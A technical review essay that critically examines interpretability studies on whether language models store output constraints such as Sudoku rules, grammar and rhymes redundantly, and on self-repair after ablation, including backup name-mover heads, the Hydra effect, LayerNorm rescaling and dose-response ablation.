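No experiment has yet shown that a language model stores a constraint so redundantly that it would still follow the constraint after an experimenter removed any one small part of the model. The best evidence of any redundancy comes from a model that could still complete a couplet after losing access to either of two tokens that carried the rhyme. In a small transformer trained on Sudoku, by contrast, changing three directions was enough to make the model reject a move it had favoured. Most other experiments can't distinguish a constraint stored in several copies from one that the model doesn't use.

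A constraint here is a condition that the output must meet, such as a grammar rule, a Sudoku rule, a rhyme, or a fact that makes an option infeasible. Language models may store constraints redundantly because constraints affect many later tokens. If the first line of a poem ends in "night", for example, the second line must lead up to a rhyme over several words, and the activation vector at each word might encode that rhyme separately. If an experimenter erases the rhyme at one position, the model may also be able to recompute it by attending to the first line again. None of the studies below set out to test this hypothesis.

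The same facts could also lead models to store fewer copies of the same information. An attention head can retrieve a single stored copy at every later token where it is needed, and a second copy is less useful if the model can recompute the information.

### The rules of Sudoku

A completed Sudoku grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine 3-by-3 boxes, each containing every digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on a solver's step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Almost every token places one digit in one cell. The model solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles.

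Linear probes trained on the activation vector at the token that marks the end of the clues predicted the digit in each cell with at most about 80 per cent accuracy. In the middle layers, however, probes perfectly decoded whether each digit was already present in each row, column and box, 243 facts in all. This representation appears abruptly at layer 4 and then stays stable. Probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed on later layers, while those trained on any layer from 4 to 7 worked on the others in that range.

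Probes could also read, again perfectly, which digits each cell could still take. A digit can go in an empty cell only if the row, column and box all lack it, so these 729 facts aren't extra copies, and the direction for each could be the sum of the corresponding row, column and box directions. If those three are orthogonal and equally long, then for a given digit, the directions for two cells that share only a row should have a cosine similarity of 1/3, rising to 2/3 if the cells also share a box. The averages at layer 6 were about 0.33 and 0.65, so counting successful probes would overestimate how much the model stores.

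To find out whether the model uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow patched three directions on each of 300 boards. On each board, the model was about to place a digit in a cell, and the patch changed that digit from "missing" to "present" in the model's record of the cell's row, column and box. Patching at layer 4 lowered the placement's average logit (the score from which the model calculates a token's probability) from 16.8 to −7.9. The model's top choice changed on 99.7 per cent of boards, usually to another legal move.

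The rest of the vector was unchanged, so these three directions were necessary for the move. Later attention heads could have reread the clues, but they didn't restore the move. Patching in the three earliest layers had a smaller effect, lowering the logit by 8.7 to 15.1. Later layers may have rebuilt part of the information from the clues, or the probes may have found worse directions in those early layers.

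This experiment made the model reject a legal move. Making it accept an illegal one would be a more direct test of how it stores the rules. That would also be harder, because the rules form an OR arrangement in which a cell's row, column or box can each rule out a digit, and often more than one does. Erasing the conflict in the row changes nothing if the column still rules out the digit. This redundancy comes from the puzzle, so it would affect any correct solver.

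Ablating single attention heads made illegal moves more likely. Replacing a head's output with its average raised the logits of illegal placements in the region the head attends to. The rise was 1.43 for a head that attends to columns 4 to 6, 1.69 for one that attends to rows 7 to 9, and 0.94 for one that attends to the central box. Logits in comparison regions fell slightly. A rise of 1.69 multiplies a placement's odds by about five, but it is much smaller than the patch's 25-logit effect and doesn't establish that the model would break a rule. Several heads cover some regions jointly. Ablating those heads together would show whether their contributions add up or one head compensates when another is removed.

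The final MLP selects the cell the model will fill. Of its 3,456 neurons, 91 each fire only when a particular cell has one possible digit left. In 98.8 per cent of such cases, the correct digit already ranks highest for that cell before this MLP acts. The neuron then raises the scores of all nine digits for the cell almost equally.

On 1,000 boards with two such cells, the researchers ablated the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. This lowered the correct placement's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The neurons are therefore close to necessary for choosing that cell next, but they aren't necessary for obeying the rules, because most of the lost probability went to the other cell, where the digit was equally certain. Ten cells have two neurons each. Ablating these one at a time would show whether either is enough on its own, but the researchers only ablated both together.

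The 243 facts also remained readable along the same directions at later steps of the solution. Each new token's vector holds its own updated version of the facts, which is the kind of copying the hypothesis predicts. But the patching experiment used the first position after the clues, where no later copies existed yet, so it couldn't show whether one position can substitute for another.

### Grammar violations

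Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that signal a breach of grammar. They used BLiMP, a set of paired sentences that differ in one word, so that one is grammatical and the other isn't. The pairs cover 13 phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. The researchers examined four layers in each of six models. They split the activations into SAE features, ranked the features by how much more active they were on ungrammatical sentences, and set the top ones to zero (15 of them in GPT-2). They then applied three criteria:

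- **Effect:** the ablation makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, and does so more than ablating random features.
- **Stability:** the log-probability of grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05 on average, with no significant difference from random ablation.
- **Preference:** after the ablation, ungrammatical sentences are on average more probable than grammatical ones, by a wider margin than after random ablation.

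The table gives the number of phenomena that met each criterion in at least one layer, whether or not the result passed the accompanying significance test.

| Model | Effect | Stability | Preference | All three in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Gemma-3 270M | 13 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
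| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

Only one of the four joint passes, in GPT-2, was statistically significant. Hardy and Padó reasonably conclude that the models have no clean set of violation detectors, but their criteria measure the features' selectivity poorly. For irregular word forms in GPT-2, the ablation changed the log-probability of grammatical sentences by only 0.016, less than random ablation did, yet it failed on stability because the difference was significant. Weak selectivity was common in GPT-2, where the averages imply that the ablation favoured the ungrammatical sentence in at least 11 of the 13 phenomena, though by as little as 0.006 and never more than 0.39.

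A more serious problem is that these models process text from left to right. After "The dogs", a model assigns probabilities to "bark" and "barks" before it has processed either. The two sentences are identical up to that point, so no feature can be more active on the ungrammatical one until the model has scored the wrong word. A feature for "the subject is plural" would help enforce the constraint, but it would be equally active in both sentences, so the comparison wouldn't raise its rank. The method therefore finds features that respond to a violation and misses those that help prevent one, unless the differing word comes before the word it clashes with.

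The authors suggest three explanations for their negative result. Their ranking may have missed the relevant features, the SAEs may not have recovered them, or the features may be spread over several layers. The third explanation might involve redundancy, but they didn't test it because they ablated only one layer at a time. A first step would be to ablate the candidates in all four layers together and compare the result with the sum of the separate effects.

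### Constraints that the prompt leaves unsaid

If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, the short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, used 100 scenarios with hidden constraints like this one. They also wrote two variants of each scenario, one in which the constraint no longer applied and one that stated it outright.

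They trained probes on the activation vector at the prompt's last token to distinguish the original scenarios from those without the constraint. The best probes reached 94.5 per cent accuracy at layer 27 of Qwen3-14B and 88.0 per cent at layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B. They then ran each model on the version that stated the constraint, and copied the entire last-token vector at the best probe's layer into the runs on the other two versions. The table shows the average gap in log-probability between the right answer and the tempting one, in nats.

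| Model | Scenario receiving the patch | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 1.40 | 7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | Constraint removed | 1.66 | 0.82 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Original | 0.49 | 0.42 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Constraint removed | 0.05 | 0.07 | +0.03 |

The patch multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 590 in Qwen but lowered them by 7 per cent in GPT-OSS. Li and colleagues infer that GPT-OSS encodes the constraint but that its later layers don't use it.

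The probe is weaker evidence of knowledge than its accuracy suggests, because the scenarios with and without the constraint differ in wording, and the probe may detect wording typical of the edit. In GPT-OSS it was already 82 per cent accurate at layer 2, where it seems more likely to be detecting wording than a conclusion about what is feasible.

The measured gap may also be a bad indicator of how GPT-OSS will answer. When the model answered freely, it was right on 76.5 per cent of the original scenarios and 86.8 per cent of those without the constraint. Yet the gap was larger on the original scenarios and almost zero on those without the constraint. GPT-OSS normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the probabilities right after the prompt may have little to do with its final answer.

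Qwen's result also doesn't show that the patch transferred only the constraint. The patch replaced the whole vector, which by layer 27 may have contained the answer "drive" as well. And if the patch carried a strong signal that the constraint applied, it should also have pushed the model strongly towards the wrong answer in the scenarios without the constraint, but the change there was only 0.84 nats. The paper interprets this small change as a sign of precision. It could also mean that later layers read from other positions that the constraint didn't apply, in which case the last token wasn't the only place that carried the information.

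### How to interpret a patch that changes nothing

The null result in GPT-OSS could mean that the model doesn't use the constraint when it scores the answers, or that it gets the constraint from other token positions after layer 20. Copies of the constraint within the last-token vector can't explain the result, because the patch replaced all of them.

Measuring the gap in the run that supplied the patch, where the constraint was stated, would do much to decide between these explanations. At layer 20, that run and the patched run have identical vectors at the last position, and both then apply the same weights, so they can differ later only because attention heads read other positions. If the gap is, say, 5 nats when the constraint is stated but 0.42 in the patched run, the decisive information must come from those other positions. If both gaps are about 0.4, stating the constraint doesn't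 change this measure, and the experiment can't be used to tell where the model stores the constraint. When the model answered freely, stating the constraint raised its accuracy from 76.5 to 94.1 per cent, so the model can use the constraint at some stage.

Even a difference between the gaps wouldn't prove redundancy, since the other positions might be the only source the model uses. To test that, a researcher could start with the run in which the prompt states the constraint and the model answers correctly. One intervention would overwrite the last-token vector at layer 20 with its value from the original scenario. Another would stop the last token from attending, in later layers, to the sentence that states the constraint and everything after it. The combination of results would settle the matter:

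| Overwrite last token | Block other positions | Do both | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | Answer breaks | Either source is enough |
| No change | Answer breaks | Answer breaks | Only the other positions are necessary |
| Answer breaks | No change | Answer breaks | Only the last token is necessary |
| No change | No change | No change | The answer doesn't depend on either source |

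Blocking attention can do damage of its own, so the researcher would also have to block an equal number of irrelevant tokens.

### Rhymes and planned words

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, ran a similar test on rhyming couplets. In Gemma3 27B, they blocked attention to the last word of the first line, to the newline token that follows it, or to both. The model still rhymed well when it could attend to either token, but not when they blocked both. This is an OR pattern, and the clearest evidence of redundancy for any constraint discussed here.

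The rhyme is stored redundantly across two token positions, but the newline token holds it only because an earlier layer copied it from the last word of the first line. Access to either token was enough for the model to rhyme. Blocking both made it fail, as expected, since the second line then had no access to the word it must rhyme with. The two tokens weren't fully interchangeable, however. When the researchers removed the first line and the final word of the second, the remaining words led the model to the right rhyme most often if it had written the line with access to both tokens.

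In a broader experiment, Maar and colleagues tried to change the rhyme in 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They multiplied the difference between the average activation vectors for first lines with two different rhymes by 1.5 and added the result at one token in one layer. Adding it at the last word worked in every model, usually in early layers. Nearly all the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. Adding it at the newline token had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in middle layers.

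When steering at the newline fails, either the rhyme isn't stored there or the unedited last word before it overrides the steering. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features favour the first explanation for Llama 3.1 8B. One Llama feature fires on words that rhyme with "night" but not on the newline after them, while a similar feature in Gemma2 9B fires on both.

Redundancy across positions doesn't imply redundancy among components. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads read both the last word and the newline token. Replacing only these heads' outputs with those from a steered run recovered 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four couplets. The two heads were therefore largely sufficient to pass on a new rhyme, but they may not be necessary, because other heads might take over if these were ablated.

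Qwen-3 models seem to look up the rhyme when it is needed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied five of these models with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but express what an MLP computes in terms of learned features. In the larger models, features that mark the approaching end of the second line direct attention back to the end of the first, and attention heads copy the sound of the rhyme from there.

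When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. Without steering, they rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers then switched the steering off and gave the models the second lines written under it, without the last word. The models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60 per cent of cases. This supports the idea that a model can work out a constraint again from the prompt, but not that it stores the constraint redundantly, because a single look-up at the end of the line needs only one copy of the constraint.

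Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler constraint. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the planned word "accountant" calls for "an" rather than "a". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made the correct article less likely, but almost entirely in cases that needed "an". "A" is much more common, so the model can produce it by default without using the planned word, which is a more likely explanation for the difference than a backup.

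Partial effects are also ambiguous evidence for redundant storage. Maar and colleagues steered models towards a different answer to a question, such as "whale" instead of "elephant". When the question strongly suggested the original answer, steering produced the new one much less often than a question about the new answer would have. They suggest that the plan is distributed across positions and layers. But the question still describes an elephant, so the model may instead be working out the answer again from those words.

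### A relation spread over many features

An experiment on semantic relations offers a useful contrast between many features and few, although these relations aren't constraints on an output. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained linear probes to recognise four relations between pairs of words, including hypernymy ("animal" is a more general word for "dog") and hyponymy ("beagle" is a more specific one). For each relation, they selected the 256 of 32,768 SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B with the largest probe weights. They added these features to unrelated word pairs and removed them from pairs that had the relation.

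| Relation | Pairs switched to the relation by adding features | Change in probe's margin after removal | Pairs no longer classified correctly after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 79% | −0.49 | 62% |
| Hypernymy | 69% | −0.18 | 35% |
| Hyponymy | 75% | −0.94 | 41% |
| Synonymy | 66% | −0.35 | 24% |

The margin is the probe's score for the relation minus its score for the closest rival, on a standardised scale. Removing features reduced the margin five times as much for hyponymy as for hypernymy. Diera and Scherp conclude that hypernymy is encoded redundantly across many features, while hyponymy relies on a compact set.

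The last column supports this contrast much less, since the two relations are only 6 points apart. The relation most affected is hyponymy by the margin, but antonymy by the share of pairs lost. The selection method may explain why hypernymy lost 35 per cent of its pairs with such a small average change in margin. The researchers ranked features by the size of their weights regardless of sign, so removing 256 of them also removed evidence against the relation. Large changes in both directions could cancel in the average while still reversing many individual classifications.

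The experiment can't establish redundancy because it measures effects on the probe, not on the model's output. A linear probe adds up fixed contributions from its features, so removing one never increases another's contribution. A small effect on the score therefore means that the remaining features supply most of the evidence, which fits many small contributions that add up. Refitting the probe after the removal would test whether the remaining features are enough to identify the relation. The researchers used 256 features for both relations. Removing increasing numbers of features would show whether hyponymy is more compact, meaning that it depends on fewer of them.

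### Is any small subset necessary?

The strong claim is that no small set of directions, components or positions is necessary for a constraint. None of these experiments establishes this, and the Sudoku results contradict it for one kind of behaviour, since three directions in a 576-dimensional space determined whether the model would make a legal move. It is not known whether an equally small edit would make that model break a rule. The model is also small and trained on a single task, so a general-purpose model may store rules differently.

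For rhyme, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that neither of two token positions in Gemma3 27B is necessary by itself. The experiments on grammar and hidden practical constraints don't support even that, because their null results have other plausible explanations. To establish the strong claim, researchers would need to remove increasingly large sets of parts together, chosen for their importance to the constraint, and find that the model kept to the constraint until it had lost a large share of the network.

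## Why can removing an important part do so little damage?

Removing an important part of a network changes the inputs to later parts, whose outputs can then change in ways that offset most of the loss. Some later parts contribute more to the right answer than before. Others normally work against that answer, and do so less once the part that promoted it is gone. Researchers call both effects self-repair, although only the first resembles a backup taking over.

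Self-repair can hide damage that plain redundancy can't. Suppose two attention heads write directly to the output, and each adds 3 points to the logit, or score, of "Mary". Removing one head lowers the score by 3 points, whether or not the other exists. The model may still choose "Mary", but with a smaller lead. If the lead hardly changes, something after the removed head must be producing a different output.

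### Name movers and their backups

The first known case involves sentences like "After Mary and John reached the park, John handed a ball to", which should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes them. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and measured success by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

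They identified a circuit of 26 heads that works in three steps:

1. Heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last word, where it turns the attention of later heads away from "John". (S stands for the subject, the repeated name.)
3. Three name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

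Two further heads, the negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

To find the heads that write the answer, the researchers replaced each head's output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They let this change reach the logits only by routes that bypass the other heads. This roughly measures the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the answer while the other components' outputs stay the same.

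They then removed all three name movers at once, by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, to about 3.4. When they measured direct effects again in the damaged model, several heads that had added little before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), now increased it.

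Wang and colleagues named eight of the new contributors backup name movers, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. In the intact model, only four of the eight behaved much like ordinary name movers. Two others copied both names equally, and the remaining two attended mainly to the repeated name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating heads one at a time barely distinguishes the eight from other heads, but that doing so after removing the name movers ranks the eight near the top.

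A circuit can also reproduce the model's behaviour without including the model's backup heads. When Wang and colleagues ran their circuit alone, it achieved 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. A smaller version without the backup or negative heads came closer, within 0.1 of the full model. They therefore proposed a stricter test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit failed this test for some sets of heads, with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

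### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and named it the Hydra effect. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts.

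The researchers compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of ablating that layer and letting all later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. To locate the compensation, they measured every later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation and added up the changes. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more.

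Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. It was also fairly regular. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between the lost direct effect and the later changes explained 92 per cent of the variance across prompts.

Two changes compensated for the ablation. Some later attention layers contributed more, and late MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the leading answer in the intact model, lowered it less. Attention accounted for more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from the MLPs.

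McGrath and colleagues illustrated the difference with two toy models, shown here with example numbers. In each, an experimenter removes a layer that adds 4 points to the answer.

| | Later layer adds, intact | Later layer adds, after removal | Output, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Takeover | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The ablation score is zero in both models, even though the first layer contributes to the output in the takeover model. In the erasure model, the later layer cancels everything the first layer adds, so the first layer has no effect on the output. The 70 per cent figure combines the two mechanisms, so it doesn't measure the model's spare capacity.

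Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, although dropout might encourage it. McGrath and colleagues wondered whether training updates sometimes break components, which would have an effect similar to dropout, but they didn't test this.

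### Repair without spare parts

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) examined single attention heads on ordinary text rather than one narrow task. It defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

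Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but it was partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes changes in later layers more than made up for the removed head, and the correct token's logit rose. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain all this and identified two that contribute.

One is LayerNorm, a step that rescales an activation vector to a standard size. Just before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a factor S, which is proportional to the vector's spread. A head that promotes the right token often writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing it tends to make the vector smaller. Dividing by the new factor, S′, then enlarges everything that remains. For a head whose output passes only through this step, the change in the logit is

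Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. No component has taken over the head's function.

This rescaling offset about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide, partly because they limited the value for each token to between 0 and 100 per cent. The result also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, S/S′ was above 1 in 91 per cent of cases with resample ablation and in every case with zero ablation.

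The other mechanism, anti-erasure, resembles the erasure model above. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In a Pythia-160M experiment, the neuron that compensated the most had usually been lowering the right token's logit before the ablation, and lowered it less afterwards.

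A few neurons often compensated for much of the loss. In Llama 7B, the most helpful neuron for a given token offset at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons differed from token to token, and the researchers selected each one after the fact from 11,008 candidates, which favours large changes. Many smaller changes elsewhere in the layer also partly cancelled one another.

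### What the backup heads respond to

Head 10.7's behaviour in the IOI task follows from what it does on text in general. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that this mechanism explains 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on ordinary text. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary" and head 10.7 suppresses it, so removing the name movers leaves the head with much less to suppress.

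The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair after the name movers were removed. Backup heads also contributed, through a different mechanism. When name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore lets the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.

So a backup head doesn't need to detect damage. It could copy the name unless it receives a signal that is present whenever a name mover has already copied it. This signal isn't just the name itself, because most backup heads behaved almost as before when McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" from the name movers' influence on later heads.

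Rushing and Nanda reported that backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text even when the model is undamaged. The backup heads also began moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The researchers suggested that each layer refines a running guess at the next token, so a later head does whatever work remains. On this view, self-repair is a by-product of how the model normally works, not a safeguard against losing parts. But they noted that some basic heads, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, don't seem to be repaired, so the idea can't apply everywhere.

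### Ablation as a dose

All these studies compared an intact model with an ablated one. Two points are too few to tell whether a later component responds gradually or switches on, so Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength of the removed signal in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which is that later components respond to an earlier signal in fixed proportion, with or without an ablation.

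They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that strongly influenced the verdict. The table shows the effect of replacing the core neurons' values with their values from the other statement in the pair. The margin is the logit of the right verdict minus the logit of the wrong one, summed over both statements in a pair.

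| Model | Core neurons | Margin, intact | Margin after swap | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

These effects are very large for one or two neurons, but they don't mean that the core supplies half of the evidence for the verdict, because a swap both removes the signal for the right verdict and inserts one for the wrong verdict. If the core were the only source of information, the swap would reverse the margin completely, a loss of 200 per cent. If the response were linear, removing the signal alone would reduce the margin by about half as much as the swap does. The average margin also stayed positive, so other parts of the network could still support the right verdict.

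To vary the signal, Ahmad and colleagues set a core neuron's activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the average of its activations on the two statements and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. The number λ is the dose. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes any information about which statement the model is reading, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the other statement. If the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, then on the true statement the three doses correspond to activations of 3, 2 and 1.

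At each dose, they measured the contribution E of many later units, most of them single MLP neurons. They replaced a unit's activation with its value on the other statement, with the core at the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive E means that the unit supports the right verdict, and a negative E that it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, most units approximately followed

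E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal about the verdict, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to that signal. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, because the core's signal makes the unit oppose the right verdict more or support it less. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, because it passes on some of the core's support.

Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for the rest of the network, because the researchers chose units that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "false" and "fake".

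A unit can look dormant even though it always responds to the core. Suppose own = 2 and γ = −2. The table compares this unit with one that switches on at dose 0.

| Dose | Core's signal | Proportional unit | Unit with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | intact | 0 | 0 |
| +½ | halved | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | removed | 2 | 2 |
| −½ | half reversed | 3 | 2 |
| −1 | fully reversed | 4 | 2 |

In the intact model, the proportional unit receives 2 points of support for the right verdict from other sources, and the core's signal exactly cancels that support. Removing the signal raises the unit's contribution to 2, and reversing it raises the contribution to 4. The unit's coupling to the core, γ, is the same in all three cases. An experimenter who compared only the intact signal (dose +1) with its removal (dose 0) would see the same result from both units and might call either one a backup.

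Many of the real units weren't dormant. One Qwen neuron had an own value of about −1.8 on each statement and a γ of about −1.2. It contributed about −2.9 in the intact model and about −0.5 after the full swap. It compensated for the swap by opposing the right verdict less strongly, and never supported that verdict within that range.

### Which dose does an ordinary ablation give?

Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses, but the experimenter doesn't choose them. Setting a core neuron to a value v gives a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ. For the neuron with activations of 3 and 1, zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, twice as far from neutral as the full swap. On the false statement it gives +2, which strengthens the neuron's original signal instead of removing it. If the law held at these doses, the unit with own = 2 and γ = −2 would contribute 6 in one case and −2 in the other.

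Mean ablation gives a dose close to zero on average when the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements. The dose for a particular pair can still be large if the neuron responds almost identically to both statements, because Δ is then small. It reached a magnitude of 5.1 in these experiments. The effect of resample ablation depends more on chance, since a value from a statement of the same kind changes little and a value from the opposite kind amounts to a swap.

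These varying doses could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't reanalyse those experiments. The varying doses also can't replace the LayerNorm explanation. In some of Rushing and Nanda's tests, the ablated head was in the last layer of a model where no attention head or MLP could respond to it, so only LayerNorm's rescaling could produce self-repair. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation in the true-or-false task, but the claim that self-repair has one mechanism doesn't hold for language models in general.

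### Switching on, or opposing all along?

The weights are fixed, so a unit that switches on is still applying the same function to a new input. Two accounts differ on the form of that function. In one, a backup does nothing until an earlier signal falls below some level. In the other, the unit responds to every change in the signal and often opposes the answer in the intact model.

The evidence for a gradual response is good in the true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the results at +½ and −½. The predictions explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. A unit's γ also tended to be larger when the core wrote along a direction that the unit's weights read strongly, so the coupling seems to be a property of the trained network. But a parabola through the same three points predicted the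 new results much better, with about a sixth of the weighted squared error, so the response is smooth but only roughly linear.

A unit that switches abruptly can also produce a smooth average, because each measurement averages 478 to 598 pairs of statements. Suppose a unit contributes either 0 or 4, and switches from 0 to 4 when the dose falls below a threshold that differs from pair to pair, with the thresholds spread evenly between −1 and +1. Its average contribution will be 0 at dose +1, 2 at dose 0 and 4 at dose −1, the same as the proportional unit in the table. Plotting the response for individual pairs would distinguish the two units.

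Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on the IOI circuit, which other researchers had mapped. They swapped the outputs of two name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, between sentences with the names exchanged, and measured how the ten circuit heads in later layers responded. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 was the strongest, with a γ of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response, apparently because it receives the name movers' signal largely through head 10.7. Its response became almost straight when the researchers applied the dose to head 10.7 as well.

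This confirms that negative heads oppose the name movers all along, as McDougall and colleagues had found. It is weaker evidence about the backups. Of the four backups that Wang and colleagues found most similar to ordinary name movers, one is in the same layer as the swapped heads, so the swap couldn't affect it. Two showed no reliable response, and the fourth had the smallest γ of the seven heads that followed the law. When the replacement values were chosen another way, all ten heads had a reliable γ, but the predictions were less accurate. The swap also left the third name mover, head 10.0, able to respond, which may have left less for the backups to compensate for.

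Several further tests would help to settle the dispute:

- **Remove the suspected backup from the intact model.** The right answer's lead should grow if the unit was opposing it and stay the same if the unit was contributing nothing. This test can't identify a unit whose inputs happen to cancel, like the proportional unit in the table.
- **Change the earlier signal slightly.** A proportional unit should respond to any change, but a unit with a switch shouldn't respond until the signal crosses its threshold.
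- **Strengthen the earlier signal.** At a dose of +1½, the proportional unit in the table should contribute −1, while the unit with a switch should stay at 0. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test doses above +1.

Rushing and Nanda ran a similar test in which they added a head's own output to the residual stream that it reads. In some heads, the direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added. These heads evidently respond to signals that are stronger than normal, not just to missing ones.

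Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a component that has almost no connection to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. They tested a single true-or-false judgement in four models and one name-copying task in GPT-2 small. They didn't study longer answers, where the model could also compensate at later tokens.

### How self-repair distorts importance scores

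Ablation scores can rank components in the wrong order. Suppose head A has a direct effect of 2 and later components restore 70 per cent of that effect when A is removed, while head B has a direct effect of 1 and nothing compensates for its removal. Ablation gives A a score of 0.6 and B a score of 1, although A adds twice as much to the answer.

Whether 0.6 understates A's importance depends on the mechanism. If counterweights cancel 1.4 of A's 2 points in the intact model, then A's net contribution is 0.6, and the direct effect overstates it. If a backup supplies the missing 1.4 points only after the ablation, then A was responsible for all 2 points in the intact model, and the ablation misses most of them. If the repair comes from LayerNorm, then removing A has scaled up the remaining contributions to the answer. Comparing the direct and total effects shows that something has compensated,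 but identifying the mechanism requires measuring the later components before and after the removal.

Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair often does limited harm to the search for circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after losing much of their score. Borderline components are more likely to be missed, as are components in narrow tasks where repair is almost complete. For example, removing the IOI name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent.

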